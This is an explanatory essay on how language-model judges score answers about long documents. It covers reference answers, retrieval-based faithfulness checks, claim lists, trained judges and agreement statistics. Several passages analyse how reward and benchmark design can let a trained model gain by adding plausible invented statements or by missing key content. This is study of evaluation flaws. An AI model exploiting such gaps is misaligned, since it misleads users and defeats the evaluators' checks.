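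How much harm this does depends on how the judge treats statements it can't check. If it gives credit for them, a model gains by adding anything that sounds plausible. If it ignores them, as An and colleagues instructed, A, B and C all get the same rating, and the model isn't penalized for inventing a clause. If it deducts points, B loses points along with C, and the safest answer is a short one that covers only what an expert is likely to have written down. Bai and colleagues report that GPT-4 marked down excessively long answers, which suggests it deducts points, at least when there is a lot of extra text.

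None of these policies rewards a model for distinguishing true extra statements from false ones. If a true extra statement is worth one point to the user and a false one loses three, then adding a statement that is true with probability p has an expected benefit of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 75%. A good assistant would add only statements above that threshold. But when the judge can't check the extra statements, the expected change in rating doesn't depend on p, so a model gains nothing by being selective. This applies only to statements outside the reference, since accuracy still improves the rating for anything the reference covers.

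Answer D poses a different problem because the information GPT-4 has is wrong. If D gets a 2 instead of a 10, the model's average over fifty questions falls by 0.16. A model that also overlooks the amendment gets full marks, so the benchmark rewards missing something important deep in a long document, which is the failure it was designed to find.

Such cases should be rare after two experts have verified each answer, but Bai and colleagues don't give an error rate. For a rough idea, 2 of the 70 questions that they later checked in LongBench v2 had something wrong with them. Suppose that 3% of the reference answers are mistaken and that a model gets 40% of the questions wrong, independently of the experts. Ignoring the cases in which both are wrong, the expert is at fault in about 4% of their disagreements:

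(0.03 × 0.60) / (0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.40) ≈ 0.04.

If the model gets only 5% wrong, the share rises to 37%. A reference that was good enough for the models of January 2024 can therefore be too poor for much better ones. It would be worth having a person check every case where several strong models agree with each other but not with the expert.

### In defence of the design

The contract example is a worst case, and Bai and colleagues chose their questions to avoid it. If a question asks for a calculation or the order of five events in a film script, a correct reference contains everything that matters, and a model can add little to it. For these questions, comparing an answer with the reference is nearly as good as comparing it with the document.

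Comparing an answer with the expert's works less well for summaries, which LongBench-Chat also includes. Two people who summarise the same 100-page report will choose different points, and both summaries may be good. If a model picks important points that the expert didn't, its summary looks to GPT-4 as if it missed some points and added others. The restriction on open-ended questions excludes poems but doesn't remove this problem.

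A stronger argument for the design is that the reference comes from an expert who doesn't share the models' weaknesses. If language models tend to overlook things in the middle of a long text, a model judge that reads the text itself may overlook the same things and give full marks to an incomplete answer. An expert who reads from beginning to end can include the overlooked material in the reference, where even a judge with a small context window can use it. The design can therefore be quite good at detecting missing content that the expert thought worth including, but it is weaker at judging content that isn't in the reference.

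At a dollar per run, a developer can afford to test dozens of versions of a model during training. Human rating is far slower. In the published version of L-Eval, An and colleagues report that each human rater took about 30 hours, spread over four days, to rate seven models on 85 questions. Cost also limited their use of GPT-4. A preliminary comparison of four models on four of their datasets cost $125, so they had GPT-4 judge only 96 of the open-ended questions for the full comparison. Adding the documents to the judge's prompts would have made this much more expensive.

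Prices per token vary, but $50 for a run with documents is not a large sum for a company that trains models. Cost alone would hardly justify leaving the document out today.

### Who has used it since

Zhang and colleagues used all fifty questions in October 2024, with GPT-4o as judge. They had trained models with a reward that favours, among other things, faithful and complete answers, and their results include a real example of the problem with extra statements. The average answer from their version of Llama 3.1 8B went from 21.8 separate facts to 32.9, and when GPT-4o rated the LongBench-Chat answers, it could compare the additional facts only with the reference.

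In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues did check facts against the documents. They took 260 questions, 20 from LongBench-Chat and the rest from LongBench, and had the smaller GPT-4o mini compare each fact with relevant passages. The share of supported facts rose slightly, from 91.9% to 92.9%. But because the answers contained so many more facts, the number of unsupported ones also rose, from about 1.8 to 2.3 per answer. Whether the extra supported facts are worth the extra unsupported ones depends on the reader, but the model's LongBench-Chat score, which rose from 69.8 to 72.6 out of 100, doesn't show that both increased.

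Si, Zhao and colleagues (2024) followed the original procedure closely in *GATEAU*, a study of how to select training data. They used the same prompt, averaged two runs and chose the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to match Bai and colleagues. To rate the training examples themselves, long texts included, they used GPT-4 Turbo because of its larger context window.

Alibaba adopted the benchmark for its Qwen models. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) both use it as one of three long-context tests, alongside RULER and LV-Eval. The later report describes it as a dataset for evaluating "human preference alignment in long-context tasks". That description is generous, since GPT-4's scores mostly measure how well an answer agrees with one expert's.

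LongBench-Chat scores from different papers are not comparable. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M, a small model from Zhipu AI, a score of 7.82. *LongPO* (2025) gives it 5.03, using only the English questions and a judge it calls "GPT-4-128K". In the same column, *LongPO* lists a score of 8.40 for GPT-4 that it took from earlier published results, not a new run.

Two other models appear in both *LongPO* and the work of Zhang and colleagues. GLM-4-9B-Chat scores 6.86 on all fifty questions with GPT-4o as judge but 5.67 on the English-only version, while Llama 3.1 8B rises from 6.02 to 6.22. Zhipu AI builds its GLM models for Chinese as well as English, so leaving out the Chinese questions may have hurt GLM's score more than Llama's. The change of judge may also have mattered, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

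Even a close copy of the procedure can give a different score. Bai and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on their 10,000 long examples with ordinary batching and got 5.95. Si and colleagues trained the same extended base model on the same long examples and got 48.8 out of 100, or 4.88 on the original scale. Differences in training or in how they ran the judge could explain the gap. Models are therefore best compared only within one paper, and only if the same judge scored all of them on the same questions.

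In 2026, researchers still use LongAlign's training data and still judge answers against a reference. *LongForge* (2026) uses the LongAlign data as a baseline and compares the resulting models on LongBench v2 and MRCR, which a program can score. Llama 3.1 8B trained on that data gets 25.2% on LongBench v2, about what guessing would give.

*Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) also uses a judge that doesn't see the document, but for narrower questions. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides whether a model's answer matches the correct answer on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. Training on two of the paper's datasets uses a similar prompt, also without the document, to produce the reward. The judge must look only at the final answer and reply with 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. If the correct answer is "Yes", a reply that begins "Yes, because" counts as correct regardless of the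 reason it gives.

This is a sensible way to avoid penalising explanations in a benchmark with short, definite answers. When used as a training reward, however, it gives true and invented explanations the same reward, so this part of training does not directly favour true ones.

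## Judges that check the answer against the document

A judge that has only a reference answer can't tell a true extra detail from an invented one. For that it needs to know what the document says, and researchers have tried three ways of telling it:

- Whole document: the judge's prompt contains the full text. Nothing is missing, but the judge has to find the relevant passages itself.
- Retrieved passages: a search program picks a few short passages for each statement in the answer, and the judge reads only those.
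- List of claims: a model first reduces the source, or a summary of it, to short claims. The judge then compares the answer with the list.

In a 2024 test, a judge model matched human choices better when it worked through the document in pieces than when it got the whole text at once. Judges have improved a lot since then, but the evidence on 2026 models comes from a benchmark in which an automatic metric, rather than a person, decided which answer was better.

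### Four scores from one judge

Zhang and colleagues built LongReward to produce rewards for training models on long documents. A judge model, GLM-4 in their experiments, gives each answer four scores from 0 to 10, and the reward is the average.

The judge gives two of the scores, helpfulness and logicality, without seeing the document. Helpfulness measures whether the answer is relevant, thorough and in the requested format. Logicality measures whether it contradicts itself or contains faulty reasoning or arithmetic. In one example, a user asks when the Russian occupation of Kherson began and ended. The answer first gives 24 February 2022 as the beginning, then says that Russian forces captured the city on 2 March, an inconsistency that a reader can notice without the document.

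Faithfulness does require the document, and LongReward measures it with retrieved passages:

1. The judge splits the answer into n factual statements, roughly one per sentence. It leaves out introductions, summaries and conclusions drawn from earlier parts of the answer.
2. For each statement, a search program returns the five most relevant chunks of the document, each 128 tokens long.
3. The judge compares the statement with these chunks and gives it a value a of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for no support.
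4. The faithfulness score is 10·Σaᵢ/n.

The Kherson answer also says that Russia announced its withdrawal on 10 November, but the source gives only the month. A statement like this would probably count as partly supported. The date might be right, but faithfulness measures only whether the document supports it.

The method adapts FActScore, which splits an answer into much smaller facts. Zhang and colleagues keep sentences whole because models often copy them from the document, and copied sentences make the source passage easier to find. Keeping sentences whole also leaves fewer statements to check.

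To rate completeness, the judge has to find what the answer leaves out, so it starts from the document. LongReward cuts the document into chunks of 4,096 tokens, and the judge extracts whatever is relevant to the question from each one. The judge then reads all the extracts together with the answer and rates how well the answer covers them. Zhang and colleagues chose this procedure because models tend to overlook information in the middle or towards the end of very long texts.

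Another of their examples shows why both checks are useful. One model, asked for the three wishes of Zefir, a character in a film script, left out the second wish and made up another. A search for the made-up wish should find no support in the script, but a judge can discover the missing wish only by going through the script.

Suppose an answer contains eight statements, and the document fully supports six, partly supports one and doesn't support the other. Its faithfulness score is 10 × (6 + 0.5)/8, or 8.1. If it also gets 9 for helpfulness, 10 for logicality and 6 for completeness, the reward is 8.3.

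Scoring this answer would take 37 calls to the judge. A 100,000-token document has 25 chunks, so the judge would need 25 calls to extract information and one to rate completeness. Splitting the answer into statements takes another call, checking the statements takes eight, and rating helpfulness and logicality takes one each. The total is in line with the "tens of API calls" that Zhang and colleagues mention as a limitation. LongReward keeps each prompt short, but it doesn't reduce how much the judge has to read, because the completeness check covers the whole document.

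### What LongReward can miss

In the earlier example of a question about ending the invented contract early, answer B added a real clause about paying for finished work, and answer C made up a duty to return equipment. If each answer has three statements, B gets 10 for faithfulness and C gets 6.7. If their other scores are equal, B's reward is about 0.8 points higher.

It is harder to catch a model that overlooks the amendment near the end of the contract, which shortens the notice period from 90 days to 60. The model will answer "90 days", and when the search program looks for passages about 90 days' notice, it finds the original clause, which fully supports that answer. If the amendment isn't among the five chunks, the judge gives the wrong answer full marks for faithfulness.

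The completeness check might still catch the mistake, since the judge goes through every part of the contract, but it reads each chunk separately. If the amendment says "in clause 14.2, replace 90 with 60", that chunk alone doesn't show that clause 14.2 is about notice. Even if the amendment gets into the extracts, the final prompt covers only what the answer omits. The judge may deduct points for the missing amendment, but the prompt doesn't instruct it to mark "90 days" as false.

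A judge with the whole contract in its prompt could connect the two clauses if it reads well enough, which is the main argument for showing a judge the whole document. Splitting the document makes each reading task easier but can separate passages that make sense only together.

The formulas also have weaknesses. Faithfulness is scored as a share of the statements, so adding true statements raises the score even when a false one remains. One false statement out of two gives a score of 5, but one out of ten gives a 9, even if the false statement is the only one the user cares about. An invented detail also gets the same 0 as a direct contradiction of the document.

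The average can also hide serious faults. An answer that is on topic, consistent and entirely made up could get 10 for helpfulness, 10 for logicality and 0 for the other two, which gives a reward of 5. That may not matter much when a developer only wants to pick the best of several answers, but 5 out of 10 would be far too high a mark for such an answer judged on its own.

### The test on 464 pairs

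Zhang and colleagues tested whether LongReward ranks answers the way people do. They sampled answers to LongBench-Chat questions from their fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and rated them by hand, which produced 464 pairs with a human preference. They counted how often each automatic method's ranking matched that preference. Unlike a correlation between scores, this measure doesn't depend on how far apart the two answers' scores are.

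| Method | Agreement with the human choice |
|---|---|
| LongReward | 66.2% |
| LongReward without helpfulness | 63.1% |
| LongReward without logicality | 62.3% |
| LongReward without faithfulness | 57.8% |
| LongReward without completeness | 57.8% |
| Reward model that ignores the document | 58.3% |
| GLM-4 with the whole document | 57.1% |

The last two rows are too close to rank. They differ by five or six pairs, and with 464 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.3 points. So the test doesn't show that GLM-4 with the document judged worse than a model that never saw the document. GLM-4's prompt also explained all four criteria and asked for an analysis before the choice, so a lack of instructions doesn't explain its low score.

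LongReward's lead over both is more convincing, at 37 to 42 pairs. But the usual formulas overstate its certainty, because the pairs come from only fifty questions, about nine per question. If LongReward happens to do well on a few documents, it can gain many pairs at once.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cutting up the document either. LongReward rated each answer separately, with scored examples for three of the four criteria and perhaps dozens of calls, while the other GLM-4 judge chose between two similar answers in a single call. A fairer test would have GLM-4 give the same four scores with the whole document in the prompt, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

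Removing either completeness or faithfulness, the two scores that use the document, eliminates nearly all of LongReward's advantage, even though the other remains. A plausible explanation is that each score offsets a bias in the other. A judge that scores only completeness will tend to favour long answers that mention everything, including things that aren't in the document, while one that scores only faithfulness will favour short, safe answers. Removing helpfulness or logicality lowers the result by three or four points, which could partly be chance.

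Even with all four scores, LongReward disagreed with the human choice in a third of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reward with about 65% accuracy was good enough to guide training. That is plausible, because individual mistakes matter less in training than in this test. GLM-4 scored ten answers to each training question, and the developers used only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, which should be easier to tell apart than two typical answers. Random mistakes also partly cancel out over thousands of questions. In a benchmark, the judge's mistakes don't cancel out if they consistently favour one of the models.

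Training results support using the document to judge answers, though more strongly for one model than the other. With Llama 3.1 8B, LongReward raised the LongBench-Chat score by 2.8 points out of 100, while rewards from the model that did not use the document lowered it by 2.4. With GLM-4-9B, both kinds of reward helped, but LongReward added 4.4 points and the other kind added 1.8.

Two of the authors also compared the Llama model's answers before and after LongReward training, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's answer in 54% of cases and the original's in 8%, and called the rest ties. The clearest difference was in faithfulness, where the trained model won 32% of the comparisons and lost 4%. This is a good result, but they applied the same four criteria that LongReward had used in training, and readers with other priorities might have favored the trained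 model less.

### Scoring a summary claim by claim

Retrieved passages work poorly for checking summaries. A sentence such as "the family slowly loses its fortune" may be true of a novel even though no five chunks of 128 tokens support it. HELMET, a collection of long-document tasks from Yen and colleagues, therefore scores summaries with a list of claims.

GPT-4o first breaks a reference summary into short claims, such as "the brothers sell the farm". This happens only once per document. For each new summary that a model writes, GPT-4o then makes three checks:

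- Recall, R, is the share of the reference claims that the model's summary supports.
- Precision, P, is the share of the model's sentences that the reference summary supports.
- Fluency is 1 if the summary is coherent and complete, and 0 if it is incoherent, repetitive or breaks off.

The final score is F1 times fluency, where F1 is 2PR/(P + R), as in word counting. Suppose the reference contains ten claims and a model's summary has eight sentences. If the summary covers six of the claims, recall (R) is 0.6. If the reference supports six of the sentences, precision (P) is 0.75. F1 is then 0.67, so the summary scores 67 out of 100 if it is fluent and 0 if it is unreadable.

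The fluency check is crude but useful. One Mistral model repeated a single sentence about the importance of grammar hundreds of times. This output scored 0 under HELMET's method but 12.3 on ROUGE-L, not far below GPT-4o's average of 17.0 for real summaries.

In this method, GPT-4o never sees the novel and checks precision against the reference summary. A summary with two invented events therefore gets the same score of 67 as one with two real events that the reference omits. If the two unsupported sentences in the example describe real events, precision measured against the novel would be 1 and F1 would be 0.75. GPT-4o is still judging from a reference alone, but in small steps that depend less on its overall impression.

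To score summaries of legal cases, Yen and colleagues use a dataset with both a short and a long reference summary of each case. They take the required claims from the short summary and check precision against the long one, so a model has to cover only the main points and can add many true details without losing marks. Developers could do the same for other tasks by having experts write down everything an answer may contain as well as what it must contain.

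HELMET uses a simpler prompt for questions about novels and film scripts. GPT-4o compares the answer with one or more reference answers and rates its correctness from 0 to 3. The prompt allows details that the references don't mention if they are relevant to the question, so a relevant but invented detail probably doesn't lower the score.

Yen and colleagues checked most steps of the summary scoring by hand. They read 105 claims that GPT-4o had extracted from 25 reference summaries of legal cases. All the claims were correct, and GPT-4o had missed a possible key point in only one summary. They then took ten summaries each of novels and legal cases, written by Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, and judged five claims per summary themselves. They report agreement with GPT-4o as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

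| Material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Novels | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Legal cases | 0.83 | 0.72 |

These values are high, but they come from very few judgments. If half of the fifty claims about novels were present in the summaries, a kappa of 0.76 would mean six disagreements, and two more would lower it to 0.68. Most disagreements were over claims that a summary partly covered. GPT-4o tended to accept a summary that left out the name of a judge or government department, while the human raters were stricter.

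The raters checked whether one short text supports a statement from another. This is much easier than checking a summary against a novel, which is probably the main reason agreement is so high. The kappas show that GPT-4o can do the comparison, but not that the resulting score reflects how accurate a summary is or how much readers would like it.

They also apply only to GPT-4o. *Beyond Reward Engineering*, from June 2026, reports HELMET scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge. A newer model may well judge better, but its scores need their own check before anyone compares them with the older ones.

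### Giving the judge everything

Long-RewardBench, from *LongRM* (October 2025), tests judges that are given the whole document. The similarly named *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) is about judging long answers rather than answers to questions about long documents.

The benchmark has 1,900 items with contexts from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. In 1,000 of them, the judge picks the better of two answers, and in the other 900 it ranks two to four answers. It also has to explain its decision. The tasks include summarization, citation, code, mathematics, safety, answering questions about documents, and learning from examples in the prompt.

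The researchers took questions with known answers from older benchmarks, had various models answer them, and scored each answer with an automatic metric suited to the task. The higher-scoring answer counts as the correct choice, so the labels don't come from human preferences. For summaries, the metric was ROUGE-L, the same metric that gave GPT-4o and a tiny Llama model nearly equal scores on summaries of novels. A judge that disagrees with such a label may therefore be right.

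Two features of the design make bad labels less likely. The better answer typically scores 40% to 80% higher than the other, so the pairs aren't near-ties. In half of the pairs, the same model writes both answers, but it writes one under worse conditions, such as with thousands of tokens missing from the document or with distracting text added. A model that has lost part of a document will usually write a worse answer, whatever the metric. But *LongRM* doesn't report how often people would agree with the labels.

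In an initial experiment, the researchers tested four judges: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B and two models trained specifically to evaluate answers. They used two kinds of task, questions about a single document and synthetic reasoning problems, with 150 pairs at each of seven lengths. With less than 1,000 tokens of context, most judges did well, and one was right nearly every time on document questions. At 4,000 tokens, or about ten pages, all four fell below 50%. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B got every reasoning pair wrong.

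A score of 0% can't come from guessing, since random choices would get about half of the pairs right. Much of the drop comes from replies without a readable verdict, which the benchmark counts as wrong. Many judges didn't follow the required output format when the prompt contained a long document. Others gave a verdict in the right format but didn't base it on the document, or wrote an explanation that favoured one answer and then chose the other.

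A wider set of judges shows how different the causes can be. These are the percentages of correct choices between two answers, across all the tasks:

| Context length | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 57.9 | 61.4 | 74.9 | 44.0 | 53.9 |
| 8K | 49.0 | 57.1 | 59.7 | 13.6 | 48.2 |
| 16K | 57.5 | 59.6 | 44.5 | 0 | 34.9 |
| 32K | 56.5 | 64.2 | 32.8 | 0 | 23.4 |
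| 64K | 64.7 | 69.8 | 45.7 | 0 | 44.8 |
| 128K | 80.9 | 80.8 | 36.5 | 0 | 25.2 |

Gemma 2 has a context window of about 8,000 tokens, so its scores of zero don't measure how well it judges. Qwen3 8B is a less extreme case. If all its valid verdicts were guesses, its score of 25.2% would mean that about half of its replies were unusable.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5 72B do best on the longest documents, probably because the tasks change along with the length. In the benchmark as a whole, about 60% of the items at 4,000 tokens are summaries or safety questions. At 128,000 tokens, there are no safety questions, and 45% of the items are questions about a single document. The table therefore can't show how much harder judging becomes as a document grows. The initial experiment is better for that because it used the same two kinds of task at every length, but it covered only a few models.

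Gemini's results by task also raise doubts about the labels. Its judgments matched the labels on 80% of the mathematics pairs but only 57.5% of the summary pairs. Summaries may be harder to judge. However, the summary labels come from ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and a good judge that ignores overlap would often disagree with them.

### Training a judge to use a long context

Extending a judge's context window doesn't solve the problem. A 7B judge model called Con-J improved somewhat on long documents after this change but got worse at judging short ones. The researchers then developed a two-stage training method, also called LongRM.

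The difficulty is getting reliable verdicts on long documents to train on, if even strong models make mistakes with them. The researchers' solution is to make the document short while a strong model judges it, then long again for training:

1. Find the passages that matter for the question and remove the rest.
2. Have a strong model evaluate the answers with only these passages. It can also see the correct answer.
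3. Put the removed text back, up to 128,000 tokens.
4. Train the judge to give the strong model's evaluation with the full text in front of it.

The next stage deals with explanations that don't match the verdict. Several strong models score each answer separately and explain their scores. The explanation that best fits the majority view is used as a good example, and those that fit it worst as bad ones. Training then makes the judge more likely to write the good explanation than the bad ones. For an 8B model, the two stages together take at most 36 hours on eight A100 processors.

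Training raised Qwen3 8B's average score over the six lengths from 38.4% to 62.1% and Con-J's from 30.7% to 58.4%, compared with 61.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen3 8B's score rose from 25.2% to 87.0%.

However, part of this gain requires no better judgment, because a judge that always gave a valid verdict but chose at random would score 50%. Reaching 50% would account for 11.6 of Qwen3's 23.7-point gain and 19.3 of Con-J's 27.7. The rest is a real improvement in picking the labelled answer, but a final score of about 60% is still not much better than guessing. On a benchmark of short conversations, Con-J kept its score, while Qwen3 fell from 81.5% to 78.1%.

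A further test suggests that the trained judges learned something useful about documents. The researchers had a model answer 4,000 questions about long texts twice each, then used the trained Con-J to choose which answers to train the model on. This raised the model's scores on the original LongBench tasks. Training on the dataset's own answers lowered them, and choosing answers with an ordinary short-context reward model didn't help. The result is evidence from outside Long-RewardBench, though it doesn't show that people would prefer the resulting answers.

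### How well 2026 models judge

Nearly all of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer ones on 243 pairs from Long-RewardBench. It mainly covers decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing text, but it also includes several current chat models as judges. All of them received the whole document.

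| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 81.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 71.8% |
| Jev 1.14, a decision model | 70.8% |
| Kev-4B, a small decision model | 55.6% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the sample is small and stops at 64,000 tokens. But GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% at every length, so the sudden failure at 4,000 tokens is not a general property of model judges. Small models can still fail this way. Kev-4B got 78.0% right at 4,000 tokens, about the same as the chat models, and then lost about 20 points at 8,000. Subramanian suggests retrieving or filtering the relevant passages before giving long inputs to a small decision model, so retrieval may remain useful for small judges even if the best ones no longer need it.

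Judges score far lower on long documents than on short questions. On JudgeBench, where one of two short answers is objectively wrong, Opus 5.5 chose correctly 94.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 with reasoning 93.1%. GPT-4o had done little better than guessing in 2024. Opus scored more than 20 points lower on long documents, but the labels, rather than document length, could explain some of that gap.

Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong and a judge is truly right in a share t of the pairs. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the wrong labels, its measured accuracy is

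m = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e.

With 10% of the labels wrong, GPT-5.6's 81.3% would correspond to a true accuracy of 89%. With 19% wrong, even a perfect judge would score only 81%. Nobody has measured how many labels are wrong, so GPT-5.6 could be anything from a fairly good judge to a nearly perfect one. Its accuracy hardly changes with length, which is consistent with the difficulty of the tasks or the labels themselves limiting its score, rather than length.

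The same uncertainty affects the comparison between GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5. The ten-point gap on 243 pairs is probably not chance, but Opus could be worse at reading long documents or could disagree more often with metrics such as ROUGE-L. To find out which, a person would have to read the pairs on which the two models differ. The pairs also provide very little evidence about the longest documents, since only 17 have contexts of around 64,000 tokens and none are longer.

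For a benchmark like LongBench-Chat, the most useful next test would be to give a current model the 464 pairs that Zhang and colleagues rated, along with the documents, and ask it to judge them. The pairs have human labels, and the results can be compared with those from 2024. The judge would read about 16.5 million words if the documents are average in length, counting each Chinese character as a word. If GPT-5.6 scored well above LongReward's 66.2%, there would be little reason to keep cutting documents into pieces for the strongest judges.

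## What agreement between a model judge and human raters shows

A model judge's scores are useful only if people would rate the answers similarly. To check this for LongBench-Chat, Bai and colleagues had two doctoral students rate answers by hand. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the students' ratings slightly better than the students' did with each other, and Bai and colleagues took this as proof that the metric is reliable.

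The study shows that GPT-4 can mark an answer against an expert's reference about as well as a careful person can. It doesn't show that people prefer the higher-scoring answers, because the students marked against the same reference. It also shows very little about whether GPT-4 can pick the better of two similar answers.

### Four measures of agreement

Yen and colleagues used Spearman's rho (ρ) to compare rankings of models, but it can also compare two raters' rankings of n answers. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of answer i. It holds only when there are no ties. Ties are unavoidable when 300 answers get whole-number scores from 1 to 10, so tied answers share their average rank and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

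Kendall's tau (τ) counts pairs of answers. A pair is concordant if both raters put the same answer ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

If there are no ties, the two raters order (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs the same way, so a τ of 0.7 means they agree on the order of 85% of pairs. A common variant, τ-b, has a smaller denominator to allow for ties.

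Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, not on how high they are. Suppose a person scores five answers 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and a judge scores them 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. Then ρ and τ are both 1, although the judge scores every answer two points lower.

Percentage agreement, Pₒ, is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. In this example it is zero. It does not account for agreement by chance. If 90% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer without reading it agrees with an accurate rater 90% of the time.

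Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random, at their usual frequencies. It is calculated by multiplying the two raters' frequencies for each verdict and adding the products. For the judge that accepts everything, Pₑ is also 90%, so κ is 0. For the harsh judge, Pₑ is 12% and κ is −0.14.

Standard κ ignores the size of a disagreement, so a 7 against an 8 counts the same as a 1 against a 10. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, had people score 100 machine translations on a five-point scale. Raters who worked from the same reference translation had an average κ of 0.20, which rose to 0.66 when one-point differences no longer counted as disagreement.

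None of the four measures shows why two raters agree. For example, two teachers who mark an exam with the same faulty answer key can have a κ of 1.

### LongBench-Chat's human study

Bai and colleagues collected six models' answers to the fifty questions, 300 in all. Two doctoral students from Tsinghua University each scored 200 of them from 1 to 10. Bai and colleagues call the results "crowdsourced human judgments" in the main text, which suggests a large group of strangers, and describe the raters only in the appendix.

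| | The two students with each other | GPT-4 with the reference | GPT-4 with the reference and scored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.817 | 0.788 | 0.844 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.694 | 0.656 | 0.716 |

The two students rated 200 answers each, so if each of the 300 answers got at least one rating, they had exactly 100 answers in common. By the usual approximation, their correlation of 0.817 on those 100 answers has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.87. Both of GPT-4's correlations fall inside that interval. The true interval is probably wider, because several answers to the same question aren't independent. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 agrees with the students about as well as they agree with each other, but not that it agrees with them better.

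The benefit of scored examples is more believable because the same judge rated the same answers with and without them. The true benefit would be smaller than measured if some of the 150 scored examples were also among the 300 test answers, because GPT-4 would then have had human ratings for those answers in its prompt. Bai and colleagues don't report keeping the two sets apart.

ρ and τ can't detect a judge that is consistently too harsh, but comparing average scores can. With scored examples, GPT-4's overall average scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.1 points or less. This rules out a judge that is consistently two points too strict, though averages can match even when many individual scores don't.

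### What the students were asked to do

Bai and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's scores are reliable, and the benchmark's stated purpose includes measuring how well answers match human preference. To get from the correlations to preference, one has to assume that the students' scores expressed what they preferred. Their instructions make this doubtful:

- Focus mainly on whether the answer covers the key points of the reference.
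- If the reference has several key points, count how many the answer gets right and score accordingly.
- If the answer makes a point that isn't in the reference, look for evidence in the original text, and deduct points at your discretion if it doesn't fit.
- Consider deducting points for answers that are too wordy or too general.

The students scored answers against a marking scheme and weren't asked which answer they preferred. A student who loved an answer but found only two of four key points in it was supposed to give it a middling score. GPT-4 had the same reference answer and similar instructions, so a high correlation between its scores and the students' mostly shows that it applied the scheme the same way.

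An error in the reference can improve the measured agreement. In the earlier contract example, the expert missed an amendment that shortened the notice period to 60 days. A student who follows the reference will give a low score to the correct answer, "60 days", and so will GPT-4, and their matching errors will count as agreement in the correlation.

GPT-4 scored the answers without the document, so it should have had trouble matching the students' scores if they had often looked up extra points, found them to be invented and deducted marks. The high correlation suggests that invented points were rare, that the students seldom checked for them, or that they deducted little when they found them. Bai and colleagues don't report how often the students consulted the text.

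Translation researchers have argued about whether a reference influences raters even when their task is to judge meaning. Fomicheva and Specia gave the same 100 translations to four groups of five people, each group with a different human translation as its reference. The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74 out of five. Pairs of raters with the same reference also agreed slightly more than pairs with different ones (κ = 0.197 versus 0.163). Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biased the raters.

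Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reanalysed the data and found that the confidence intervals were too narrow and that the corrected intervals overlapped. Raters within a single group also differed by as much as 0.97 points in their average scores, so the differences between groups could reflect how strict or lenient the raters were. Ma and colleagues then ran a new study and found no significant evidence of bias.

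It is therefore uncertain whether a reference distorts the judgment of people who are trying to ignore it. This hardly matters for LongBench-Chat, because the students were told to score by the reference.

There is a good case for scoring answers against an expert's. If the question asks for a total from a financial report, the user wants the right total, and an expert's answer is a better guide to that than a rater's taste. But the score then measures correctness and coverage as the expert saw them. The MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues is better evidence about preference because its raters simply chose between answers, though only short ones.

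### Two people as a yardstick

A judge can agree with each of two people more closely than they agree with each other, because both people make mistakes. Suppose each student's score is the answer's real quality plus a random error, and the errors are independent and equally large on average. If the two students' scores correlate at r, each student's scores correlate with the real quality at √r. With an r of 0.817, a perfect judge would therefore have a correlation of about 0.90 with either student.

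On the same assumptions, GPT-4's correlation of 0.844 with a student would mean a correlation of 0.844/0.904, or 0.93, with real quality, making GPT-4 slightly more accurate than either student. That is quite possible, since people get tired and score less consistently over 200 answers. But "real quality" in this calculation means whatever the students' scores have in common, and both students had the same reference. GPT-4 may well be better than a student at measuring how closely an answer matches that reference.

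A judge can "surpass" human raters more easily when the raters are less careful. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, give the extreme example of a program that labels at random. If two people disagree about an item, a third label can match one of them or neither, so it can't do worse than they did. On a dataset with many such items, the random program may appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other.

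They found a milder version of this with real judges. In one test, five people had labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Over the whole dataset, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic related to κ, was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the human majority. But on the 58% of items where all five people gave the same label, the model's alpha was 0.83 and it got 11% of the labels wrong. The overall figures could easily mislead a developer into concluding that the model is as good as a person.

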